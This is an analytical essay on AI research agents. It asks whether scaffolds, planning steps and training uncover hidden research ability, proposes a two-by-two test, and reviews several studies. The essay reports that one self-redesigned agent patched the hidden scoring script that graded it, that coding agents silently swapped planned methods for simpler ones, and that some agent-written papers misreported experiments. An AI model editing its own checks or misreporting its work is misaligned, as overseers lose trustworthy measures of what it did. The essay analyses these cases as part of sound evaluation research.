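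The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to repair the scaffold. They gave it the pilot results, the full logs and OpenClaw's documentation, and told it to prevent the failures they had seen. Like the research agents, Fable 5 overreacted to thin evidence, making sweeping changes based on single examples. It also added and removed rules without addressing the main problems. However, Anthropic deliberately limited this model's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have hurt its performance here.

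Finally, the researchers gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with the same time and money limits. They used the "ultra" setting, in which several agents work together. Whenever the agent stopped early, a loop had another copy of the model review the draft, then sent the agent back to work.

This run also ended badly, with no novel contribution, underpowered experiments, and a draft that had misformatted figures and no appendices. The agent did find and use a dataset with a real shift, whereas the OpenClaw agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Kirgis and colleagues treat the similar failures as evidence that the scaffold was not at fault.

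The Codex agent, however, planned in almost the opposite way from the other two. It spent most of its time on different hypotheses and began to scale one up only after most of its money was gone. It used all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining, and could afford only a couple of rounds of writing.

Early commitment may therefore be less fixed in current models than the main runs suggest. The Codex agent may have explored longer because it reread its instructions on every turn and so could not lose track of the rule to explore. But the model changed along with the scaffold, and a single run can't separate their effects. Longer exploration also may not be enough to produce a good paper, since the agent that explored longest still produced a poor one.

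### How much the scaffold could explain

The study consists of five runs: two pilots, two main runs and the Codex run. No two runs differ only in whether the agent had to plan. A direct test would run the same model on the same question several times with the planning requirement and several times without it. That would be expensive, at over $1,000 in model calls per run, plus GPUs and days of expert grading.

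A more specific worry is a bug in OpenClaw that crashed the session. The researchers patched the scaffold to restart the agent with a short summary of the error and a pointer to its project files. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the persona run, and each time the agent lost some of its working context. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because the run with far more resets produced a paper of similar quality and failed in similar ways. That is reasonable, but both runs had resets, so there is no run without them for comparison. A restart that drops working context could also cause the agent to lose a rule about exploration.

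The task may have led the TabPFN agent towards its negative result. The agent had to deliver a paper and could not report that it had failed. After its six approaches failed, a paper arguing that nothing could work was an obvious way to meet the requirement. The researchers acknowledge this, but say a person in the same position might have gone back much earlier, with enough time left to try something else.

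The team's collaborators also thought the scaffold could matter. In the survey before the runs, eleven of the twelve thought a stronger scaffold would or might fix a failure. Seven of the twelve expected poor creativity and judgment to be the immediate cause if an agent fell short of an acceptable paper. These answers are compatible, because a scaffold might make up for poor judgment. But they are only predictions, and some of the collaborators' other predictions were wrong. Nine of eleven respondents expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, yet the agents got past every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw bug.

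In August 2026 the researchers planned to repeat the method on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and with improved scaffolds. No results seem to be public yet. A separate project, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), let agents choose the question as well. Two recent models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed five of the resulting papers and gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. AI reviews are weak evidence, but the scores fit the same pattern of competent work on unambitious ideas.

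### Written plans that agents abandoned

A scaffold can require a written plan instead of reserving time for planning. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to get from an idea to a finished paper with a pipeline of six agents. One agent proposed ideas, another turned an idea into testable hypotheses, and a third wrote a plan with step-by-step tasks and precautions against likely failures. Claude Code then carried out the plan. The remaining agents evaluated results, decided on revisions and outlined the paper.

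| Idea | Outcome | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination among several agents without prior training together | Failed during execution | Departed from the plan; fell back on familiar tools |
| Planning inside a world model (a learned simulation of an environment) | Failed at evaluation | Departed from the plan; weak scientific judgment |
| A different training objective for a world model | Failed at evaluation | Departed from the plan; fell back on familiar tools |
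| Detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by how much the model's answers vary in meaning | Published | Fell back on familiar tools; lost track of earlier work |

All three failures involved what Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift, in which the coding agent meets an obstacle and replaces the planned method with something simpler. The project on planning inside a world model was meant to test an existing world model combined with a new kind of tree-search planner. Training hit the computing limits after 1% of its steps. The coding agent responded by rewriting the program around a standard reinforcement-learning method, which it described as more efficient, and this removed the combination being tested.

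Some plans were also wrong from the start. The plan for the new training objective assumed that the system could learn from a fixed set of recordings, but it built on Dreamer, which has to collect new data as it learns. An agent that followed this plan would have failed anyway. Another plan specified a search depth of 50,000, which added a lot of computation but no scientific value. A written plan can keep an agent on a good research direction only if the model that writes the plan can choose one.

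One of their changes to the planning stage looks more promising. The pipeline first produced a single minimal hypothesis for each idea, so even a small coding error could force a revision of the whole idea. The researchers switched to a set of related hypotheses, which let an agent drop one and continue with the others. Varied first drafts had a similar benefit on MLE-bench. The researchers also advise keeping early plans abstract, because naming datasets and libraries too soon led the models to fall back on outdated ones from their training data. Anthropic has similarly remarked that prescribed workflows hold agents back.

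Trehan and Chopra didn't test these changes separately, so their advice is based only on experience. People also made many of the decisions about direction. The researchers settled on the four ideas after consulting the people who wrote the papers that inspired them, and people ended most of the failed experiments, so the attempts are weak evidence of whether the agents could have abandoned a direction on their own. The study also used models well behind current ones, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 for coding.

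The successful attempt contrasts with the TabPFN paper, though both reported negative results. The successful attempt found that a plausible method for detecting jailbreaks fails on models with stronger safety training. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. The reviewers liked its analysis of why the method fails. So falling back on a negative result isn't necessarily bad judgment, provided the agent explains the failure and doesn't claim more than it tested.

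### Plans written in stages

A model might write better plans if it worked through them in stages. In *Structure Liberates*, Mooney, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with SciSense, a framework with eight stages taken from a theory of how analysts make sense of large amounts of information. The stages include gathering material, organising it into a structure, forming hypotheses and questioning them.

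The training data consisted of 120,000 written plans, each based on the papers cited by a real paper. For half of them, called Hindsight plans, a large "teacher" model also received a summary of the real paper and reconstructed a path that could have led to it. For the other half, called Foresight plans, the teacher received only the cited papers and proposed new directions. The researchers then trained eight smaller models, which never received the real paper.

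The Hindsight models produced more varied plans than the Foresight models by all four measures in all eight cases, and a model acting as judge rated their plans 2% higher on average. The difference in variety is surprising, because the Foresight models' training examples were not tied to a known outcome. Mooney and colleagues suggest that the Hindsight plans reflect the variety of human research because each leads to a different real paper, while the Foresight plans all reflect the tendencies of one teacher. If they are right, this supports the view that models' ideas cluster because of the models themselves, and that training on human work can reduce the clustering.

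The researchers also tested whether the plans were useful by asking a coding agent based on GPT-5.3-Codex to produce working code and a short paper from a set of cited works. The agent received a plan from a trained model with 32 billion parameters, a human-written prompt telling it how to plan, or no plan. Plans from the trained models led to higher scores than either alternative on whether the code ran, how well the work built on earlier research, and how useful it was, and hindsight plans did best.

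This is the most direct evidence here that planning can improve an agent's results, but it doesn't show that the coding agent had hidden ability. Telling the agent how to plan was less effective than giving it a plan from a model trained on tens of thousands of examples, many of them reconstructed from real papers, so much of the improvement probably came from the training. The test also covered only five sets of papers, another model judged the results, and none of the three scores measures whether the research direction was worth pursuing.

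The results also seem to conflict with the advice to keep early plans abstract. In the example Mooney and colleagues give, the Hindsight plan fixes its dataset, computing limits and many details of the method early on, while the Foresight plan opens with a broad hypothesis. Early detail may be harmful when a model fills it in from memory, but not when it comes from a model trained on sound research. A detailed plan could also be easier for a coding agent to carry out, whether or not the idea behind it is good.

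The plan came before the agent had run anything, and the researchers didn't test whether the agent revised it well when experiments failed. When experiments failed for Kirgis and colleagues' agents, they had to decide whether the idea or the test was at fault.

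## How to tell hidden ability from help that the scaffold supplies

When a detailed plan raises a coding agent's score, the plan may have pointed the agent in a better direction, or it may have been easier to carry out. The same doubt applies to nearly every scaffold that improves an agent's results. An experimenter can separate the two effects by running each scaffold both with directions the agent chooses and with directions experts supply.

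### A two-by-two test

The test needs a simple scaffold, such as Karpathy's loop, and a planning scaffold that makes the same model list several directions, compare them and try them on a small scale before it commits to one. In half of the runs under each scaffold, the agent chooses its own direction. In the other half, it only carries out a direction that experts supply and have good reason to think will work. All four groups of runs use the same problems and the same scoring scale.

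For each scaffold, the experimenter then calculates

direction gap = score with supplied directions − score with own directions

The gap estimates how much the agent loses by choosing for itself. A scaffold that helps the agent choose should shrink the gap, while one that only helps it write and debug code should raise both scores and leave the gap about the same. Here are two invented cases, with scores out of 100:

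| | Simple scaffold | Planning scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case A, own directions | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Invented case A, supplied directions | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Invented case A, direction gap | 40 | 17 | −23 |
| Invented case B, own directions | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| Invented case B, supplied directions | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Invented case B, direction gap | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In case A, the planning scaffold adds 25 points when the agent chooses its own directions but only 2 when experts have already chosen them. Better execution therefore explains about 2 of the 25 points, and better choices explain the other 23. In case B, the scaffold adds 20 points whether the agent chooses the directions or is given them, so only its execution improved. Someone who tested the agent only with its own directions would have wrongly credited that gain to the planning.

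The subtraction can mislead. If the supplied-direction runs already score 95 under the simple scaffold, they have almost no room to improve, so better execution alone will shrink the gap. The gap also shrinks if the planning scaffold makes the agent waste time comparing alternatives to a direction it has already received, and the supplied-direction score falls from 60 to 45. In case B, the score for the agent's own directions rises from a third of the supplied-direction score to half of it, so someone who compared ratios instead of differences would report better choices. The experimenter should decide on the calculation before seeing the results.

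Even a clear result like case A shows only that the agent chose better. A planning prompt that listed promising methods could produce the same numbers.

### Experiments that come close

Nobody seems to have run the full test with a planning scaffold, but a few experiments cover parts of it. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, crossed five search scaffolds with several kinds of hint. Their tasks come from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. The agent starts from one record-setting program and tries to match the next record. It works either alone or with a hint about what the next record-holder changed, written as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper. Its score is

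(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − next record's time)

If the old record is 10 minutes and the next is 8, an agent that reaches 9.5 scores 0.25. All five scaffolds had the same number of search steps. The agents used models from early 2025 or before, such as DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and they struggled to match the next record even with detailed hints. That makes the direction gap hard to interpret. An agent that can't carry out a good direction gains little from receiving one, so its gap could be small even if it chooses directions very badly.

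Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, compared own and supplied directions under a single scaffold. They built five tasks from papers that leading 2025 conferences had singled out for recognition. The agent gets each paper's data, scoring code and earlier methods, but not the paper's own method, and tries to beat the earlier methods within 12 hours and $10. Their agent, GPT-5 in a custom scaffold, did so in one of 15 runs. They then gave it a short description of each paper's central idea. Scores are fractions of the original paper's result:

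| Task | Own directions, average of three runs | Own directions, best of three | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Matching images with captions | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | no valid result |
| Generating practice data for reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
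| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution limits the agent more than ideas do, because it still fell short when given an idea that was known to work. But the results in their table leave open that the agent's choice of direction may matter more than this conclusion suggests. The scores with the hint apparently come from one run per task, so it is fairer to compare them with the agent's average score, which they beat on three of the five tasks. Scores varied too much between runs for single runs to establish how much the hint helped.

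The reinforcement-learning task shows a weakness in using expert directions as the standard. The hint described a model that generates artificial experience for another system to learn from. The agent restated the idea correctly in its plan, but its generator never produced any data, and the agent scored worse than it had with its own simpler ideas. Because the best human idea may also be the hardest to build, experts who supply directions for the two-by-two test should pick several that the agent has a reasonable chance of implementing.

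*Ground, Iterate, Trace* took the opposite approach and varied the ideas but kept the program that carried them out the same. The researchers ran proposals from their own ideation agent through the experiment-running part of the AI Scientist v2, and compared the results with those from the AI Scientist v2's own ideas. Both systems used GPT-5.4. On eight FML-bench tasks, the ideation agent's proposals scored higher on five, lower on two and the same on one, but the averages were nearly equal (0.167 and 0.160). This is weak evidence that the same model can supply better directions through a different scaffold.

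On one of the two tasks where the new ideas did worse, the researchers couldn't find the proposed mechanism in the saved code, so the score may reflect a different idea that the program substituted. Anyone running the two-by-two test should check that the agent carried out each supplied direction, because otherwise the supplied-direction score will be meaningless.

### The controls and the errors they prevent

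Both scaffolds need to use the same amount of computation, including what the planning uses. Otherwise the experimenter may credit planning with an improvement that came from more attempts. Setting equal limits isn't quite enough, because one agent may stop early. In MLE-Ideator, a fixed message telling the agent to keep improving raised scores even though it contained no ideas. The experimenter should therefore record how much computation each agent used, and make the simple scaffold continue until it has used as much as the other.

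The model and its tools should also stay the same, as when *FML-bench* gave all its agents the same code editor. If the planning scaffold comes with a newer model or a web search that the simple one lacks, a better score could come from the model or the search instead of the planning. An agent with web search could also find the withheld method online and appear to have thought of it, so Garikaparthi and colleagues limited their agents' search to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses related to the source papers.

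Another control is to keep human-written directions out of the planning scaffold, so that an expert's judgment doesn't count as the model's. If it's unclear whether an instruction counts as a direction, like the advice to tune every new optimizer, the experimenter can add it to the simple scaffold too. If the simple scaffold then does as well as the planning scaffold, the advantage came from the instruction and the planning steps added nothing.

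The final measure should be hidden from the search. An agent that can see its score will tend to find changes that suit that score, and the experimenter may mistake these for a good direction. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite agents. They rejected many rewrites because they did worse on hidden data than the version they were meant to replace. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had done better on the visible score, so without the hidden data they would have looked like progress.

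Finally, each group needs repeated runs, because a lucky run can look like an uncovered ability. The change in the direction gap combines four averages, so its error is larger than most people would guess. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s and each group has n runs, the standard error of the change is

2s / √n

With a standard deviation of 20 points and three runs per group, the standard error of the estimated effect is 23 points, as large as the entire effect in invented case A. Twelve runs per group would halve it but would take 48 runs in all. A standard deviation of 20 may be too low, since the ResearchGym agent's accuracy on the task about learning new categories averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 37 points.

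### An agent that redesigns its own scaffold

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, the company that develops AIDE, set out to improve AIDE without changing its model. An inner agent, a stripped-down AIDE running on Gemini 3 Flash, tries to improve code on machine-learning, algorithm and agent-design tasks, each with a fixed dollar budget. An outer agent, the company's production agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of it. The grade depends on data that the inner agent can't see, and a rewrite replaces the current version only if it earns a higher grade.

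In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs of the whole process accepted two and four rewrites. The researchers then compared the agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final redesigned agent | Human-designed agent |
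|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-bench | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-bench | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains over the starting agent are substantial, but that agent was a weak, stripped-down version of AIDE. The original AIDE scored 17.8% in *FML-bench*'s own comparison, so more than half of the improvement on that benchmark may only recover what the stripped-down version had lost. The final agent's lead over the human-designed agent on the same benchmark is well within the noise.

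On ALE-Bench, redesigning the scaffold raised scores about as much as switching to a much stronger model. With $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the redesigned scaffold, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting scaffold. However, 48 runs with the starting scaffold ended early because their prompts grew too long for the model to read, so part of the gain came from fixing that fault. On MLE-bench, the redesign made no clear difference to Fable 5.

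The accepted rewrites changed both how the agent chooses ideas and how it executes them. The starting agent always tried to improve its best-scoring solution. The final agent labels each solution with one of five general strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and chooses among the strategies with a rule similar to UCT. Every five steps, it also develops the best solution so far under a different strategy. These changes push the model to try different approaches without giving it information about what would work on any particular task.

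On the execution side, the final agent reads a short summary of its history instead of the whole record, and sees recent error messages when its code crashes often. Its prompts became 7 to 50 times shorter on the typical task. In benchmarks with a spending limit, shorter prompts let it take more steps for the same money, so it may have done better by trying more things. Extra steps can't explain most of the 4.9-point gain on FML-bench, where every agent had at most 100 steps. Five of the starting agent's 54 runs there stopped early, but even if all five scored zero and would otherwise have scored the average, they would account for only about 1.5 points of the gain.

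Weather forecasting is the best sign that the agent's choices improved. The final agent found the same family of changes to the forecasting model's numerical methods in all three runs. The starting agent and the human-designed agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run. If the starting agent did find it once, the model could already reach that direction, and the redesign made it do so reliably. That would be a good example of the redesign uncovering hidden ability, though it is only one task with three runs per agent.

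The redesign also shows how help can get into a scaffold without any human writing it. Claude Opus 4.7 was behind the rewrites that Gemini 3 Flash then used, so a stronger model's knowledge of how to organise a search may have contributed. One accepted change had nothing to do with research at all. On one selection task, the hidden scoring script failed every test case if a single one crashed, and the redesigned agent patched it. The repair was reasonable, but it could have raised the grade without any better solutions. A hidden measure should also be out of the agent's reach. (The patch can't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.)

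One rejected rewrite had a language model choose solutions through pairwise tournaments, and its grade was 0.09 lower than that of the version it would have replaced. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the final agent cause its gains. They also never gave the agents research directions from experts. Doing so would have shown how much of the improvement remains when the agents don't have to choose a direction themselves.

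### Minimal, custom and vendor scaffolds

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested their own scaffold and two vendors' coding agents on ResearchGym. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62 of the original papers' results, the custom scaffold with GPT-5 averaged 0.39, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24. These scores can't be used to rank the scaffolds, because each ran a different model and the vendor scaffolds had, by default, twice as much time and money as the custom one. Claude Code's average is low mainly because it produced no valid result for the main measure on three of the five tasks.

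The scoring also makes it hard to judge directions. On the task about learning new categories, the best earlier method, which came with the task, scores 0.986. Claude Code scored 0.985 and Codex 0.979. Either agent could have done slightly better by resubmitting the code it started with, even though both scores look close to matching an excellent paper. In a test of how well agents choose directions, a score of zero should mean no improvement on the starting method.

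The agents' ideas were also very similar. In more than 20 runs on the same task, every method added small trainable parts to a network and penalised changes to weights that had mattered for earlier categories. The prompt strongly encouraged the agents to search the literature, but they rarely did. Garikaparthi and colleagues suspect that the earlier methods in the starting code often shaped the agents' choices. If so, a scaffold could get more varied ideas from the same model by hiding that code until the model has proposed an idea, which would be easy to test.

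Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested a minimal scaffold called ResearchArena. They gave three vendor agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) a field of computer science, such as compiler optimization, and short guidelines for each stage from idea to paper. The agents wrote 117 papers at about $9 each. The researchers compared these papers with those from FARS, a heavily engineered commercial pipeline that reportedly spent $104,000 on about a hundred papers. An AI reviewer that reads only the finished paper gave average scores of 5.45 to Claude Code, 5.06 to FARS, 4.93 to Codex and 4.24 to Kimi Code.

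These scores are weak evidence that elaborate research scaffolds add nothing, because the systems used different models and this reviewer is poor at telling good papers from bad. It scored papers accepted by a leading conference only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored the same accepted papers 1.52 points higher. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 and Codex's by 0.42, leaving the two almost level. FARS's papers didn't go through that stricter review. The researchers judge that none of the 117 papers would meet a top conference's standard, mostly because of weak or misreported experiments.

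ResearchArena also shows that a "minimal" scaffold can still contain a good deal of human advice. Under its guidelines, the agent should read the newest papers first, look for gaps in limitations sections, and check that nobody has already published its idea. The guidelines don't name a direction to pursue, and the agents chose different kinds of work. Codex wrote mostly empirical studies (87% of its papers), Kimi Code mostly proposed new methods (79%), and Claude Code split its papers almost evenly. Since all three had the same guidelines, these differences came from the models or the vendor scaffolds, and running one model in all three vendor scaffolds would show which.

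### Whether training uncovers ability or adds it

Training a model to propose ideas changes the model itself, so it is harder to tell whether the untrained model could already propose a better direction. One way to find out is to sample the untrained model many times. Suppose it proposes a good direction 2% of the time, and training raises this to 10%. In 64 independent proposals, the untrained model would have a 73% chance of proposing that direction at least once, and the trained model would almost certainly propose it. In 200 proposals, the untrained model's chance would rise to 98%. Training would then have made an existing idea more common. If the untrained model never proposes the direction in thousands of attempts, training has probably added something.

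The difference between hidden ability and help from the scaffold is one of degree, because a model that samples for long enough might eventually produce almost any idea. A scaffold that generates only a hundred proposals will almost never see an idea that appears once in a million. It therefore makes sense to call an ability hidden only if a realistic scaffold could have found the idea and picked it out from the others.

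The results for MLE-Ideator are inconclusive. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the code, Zhang and colleagues found that training the small adviser raised the average score by 5.2 points and the average best of three runs by 6.5. If training only made the adviser's existing ideas more frequent, the trained version's lead over the untrained one should eventually shrink as both get more attempts. The lead was slightly larger for the best of three than for the average run, but three runs are far too few to show what would happen with a hundred.

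Training seems to have changed the adviser's preferences, since the untrained model already suggested all six types of idea and training changed how often it suggested each one. But these types are so broad that a new trick for preparing data would still count as one of the six. The adviser may also have learned from the rewards which suggestions work, even if it could already have written all of them. The researchers could check by training another adviser on shuffled rewards. If that adviser improved as much, the original training would mostly have made the model more likely to use what it already knew.

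### What a failed attempt at elicitation shows

A test measures a model in one setup, so its result is a lower bound on what the model could do in the best possible setup. A failed attempt doesn't lower that bound, because someone may later find a scaffold that works. The bound holds only if the agent earned its score without manipulation and can repeat it.

In *AgentIdeaBench*, newer models' scores for research ideas rose by 0.54 points a year when the models worked from a fixed dossier, and by 1.16 points a year when they could control their own literature searches. A tester who used only the dossier would therefore have missed more than half of the improvement. Stronger models tended to benefit more from the searches, which made ideas more feasible, clear and specific but left their measured originality unchanged. The models may still be capable of more originality, since better access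 to papers is only one way to elicit it.

A badly designed addition to the scaffold can make an agent look worse. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their ResearchGym agent a tool for running experiments in parallel, which should have let it test more ideas. Its average score was 0.13 with the tool and 0.39 without it. On one task, the agent treated empty logs as a sign that its three experiments had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes. Clearer status messages might have prevented this, so the result doesn't show that the model can't manage several lines of research.

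An agent's failure to choose good directions is more informative if the agent follows the planning steps and does well with supplied directions. Suppose it keeps scoring 60 with expert directions and 20 with its own, under many different scaffolds that have helped other models choose better. Poor execution would no longer explain the low score well, and a lack of judgment would become much more likely. The open-ended runs by Kirgis and colleagues don't meet these conditions. Two agents largely ignored the exploration rules, the Codex agent that did explore for longer also used a different model, and no agent in the study received an expert's direction.
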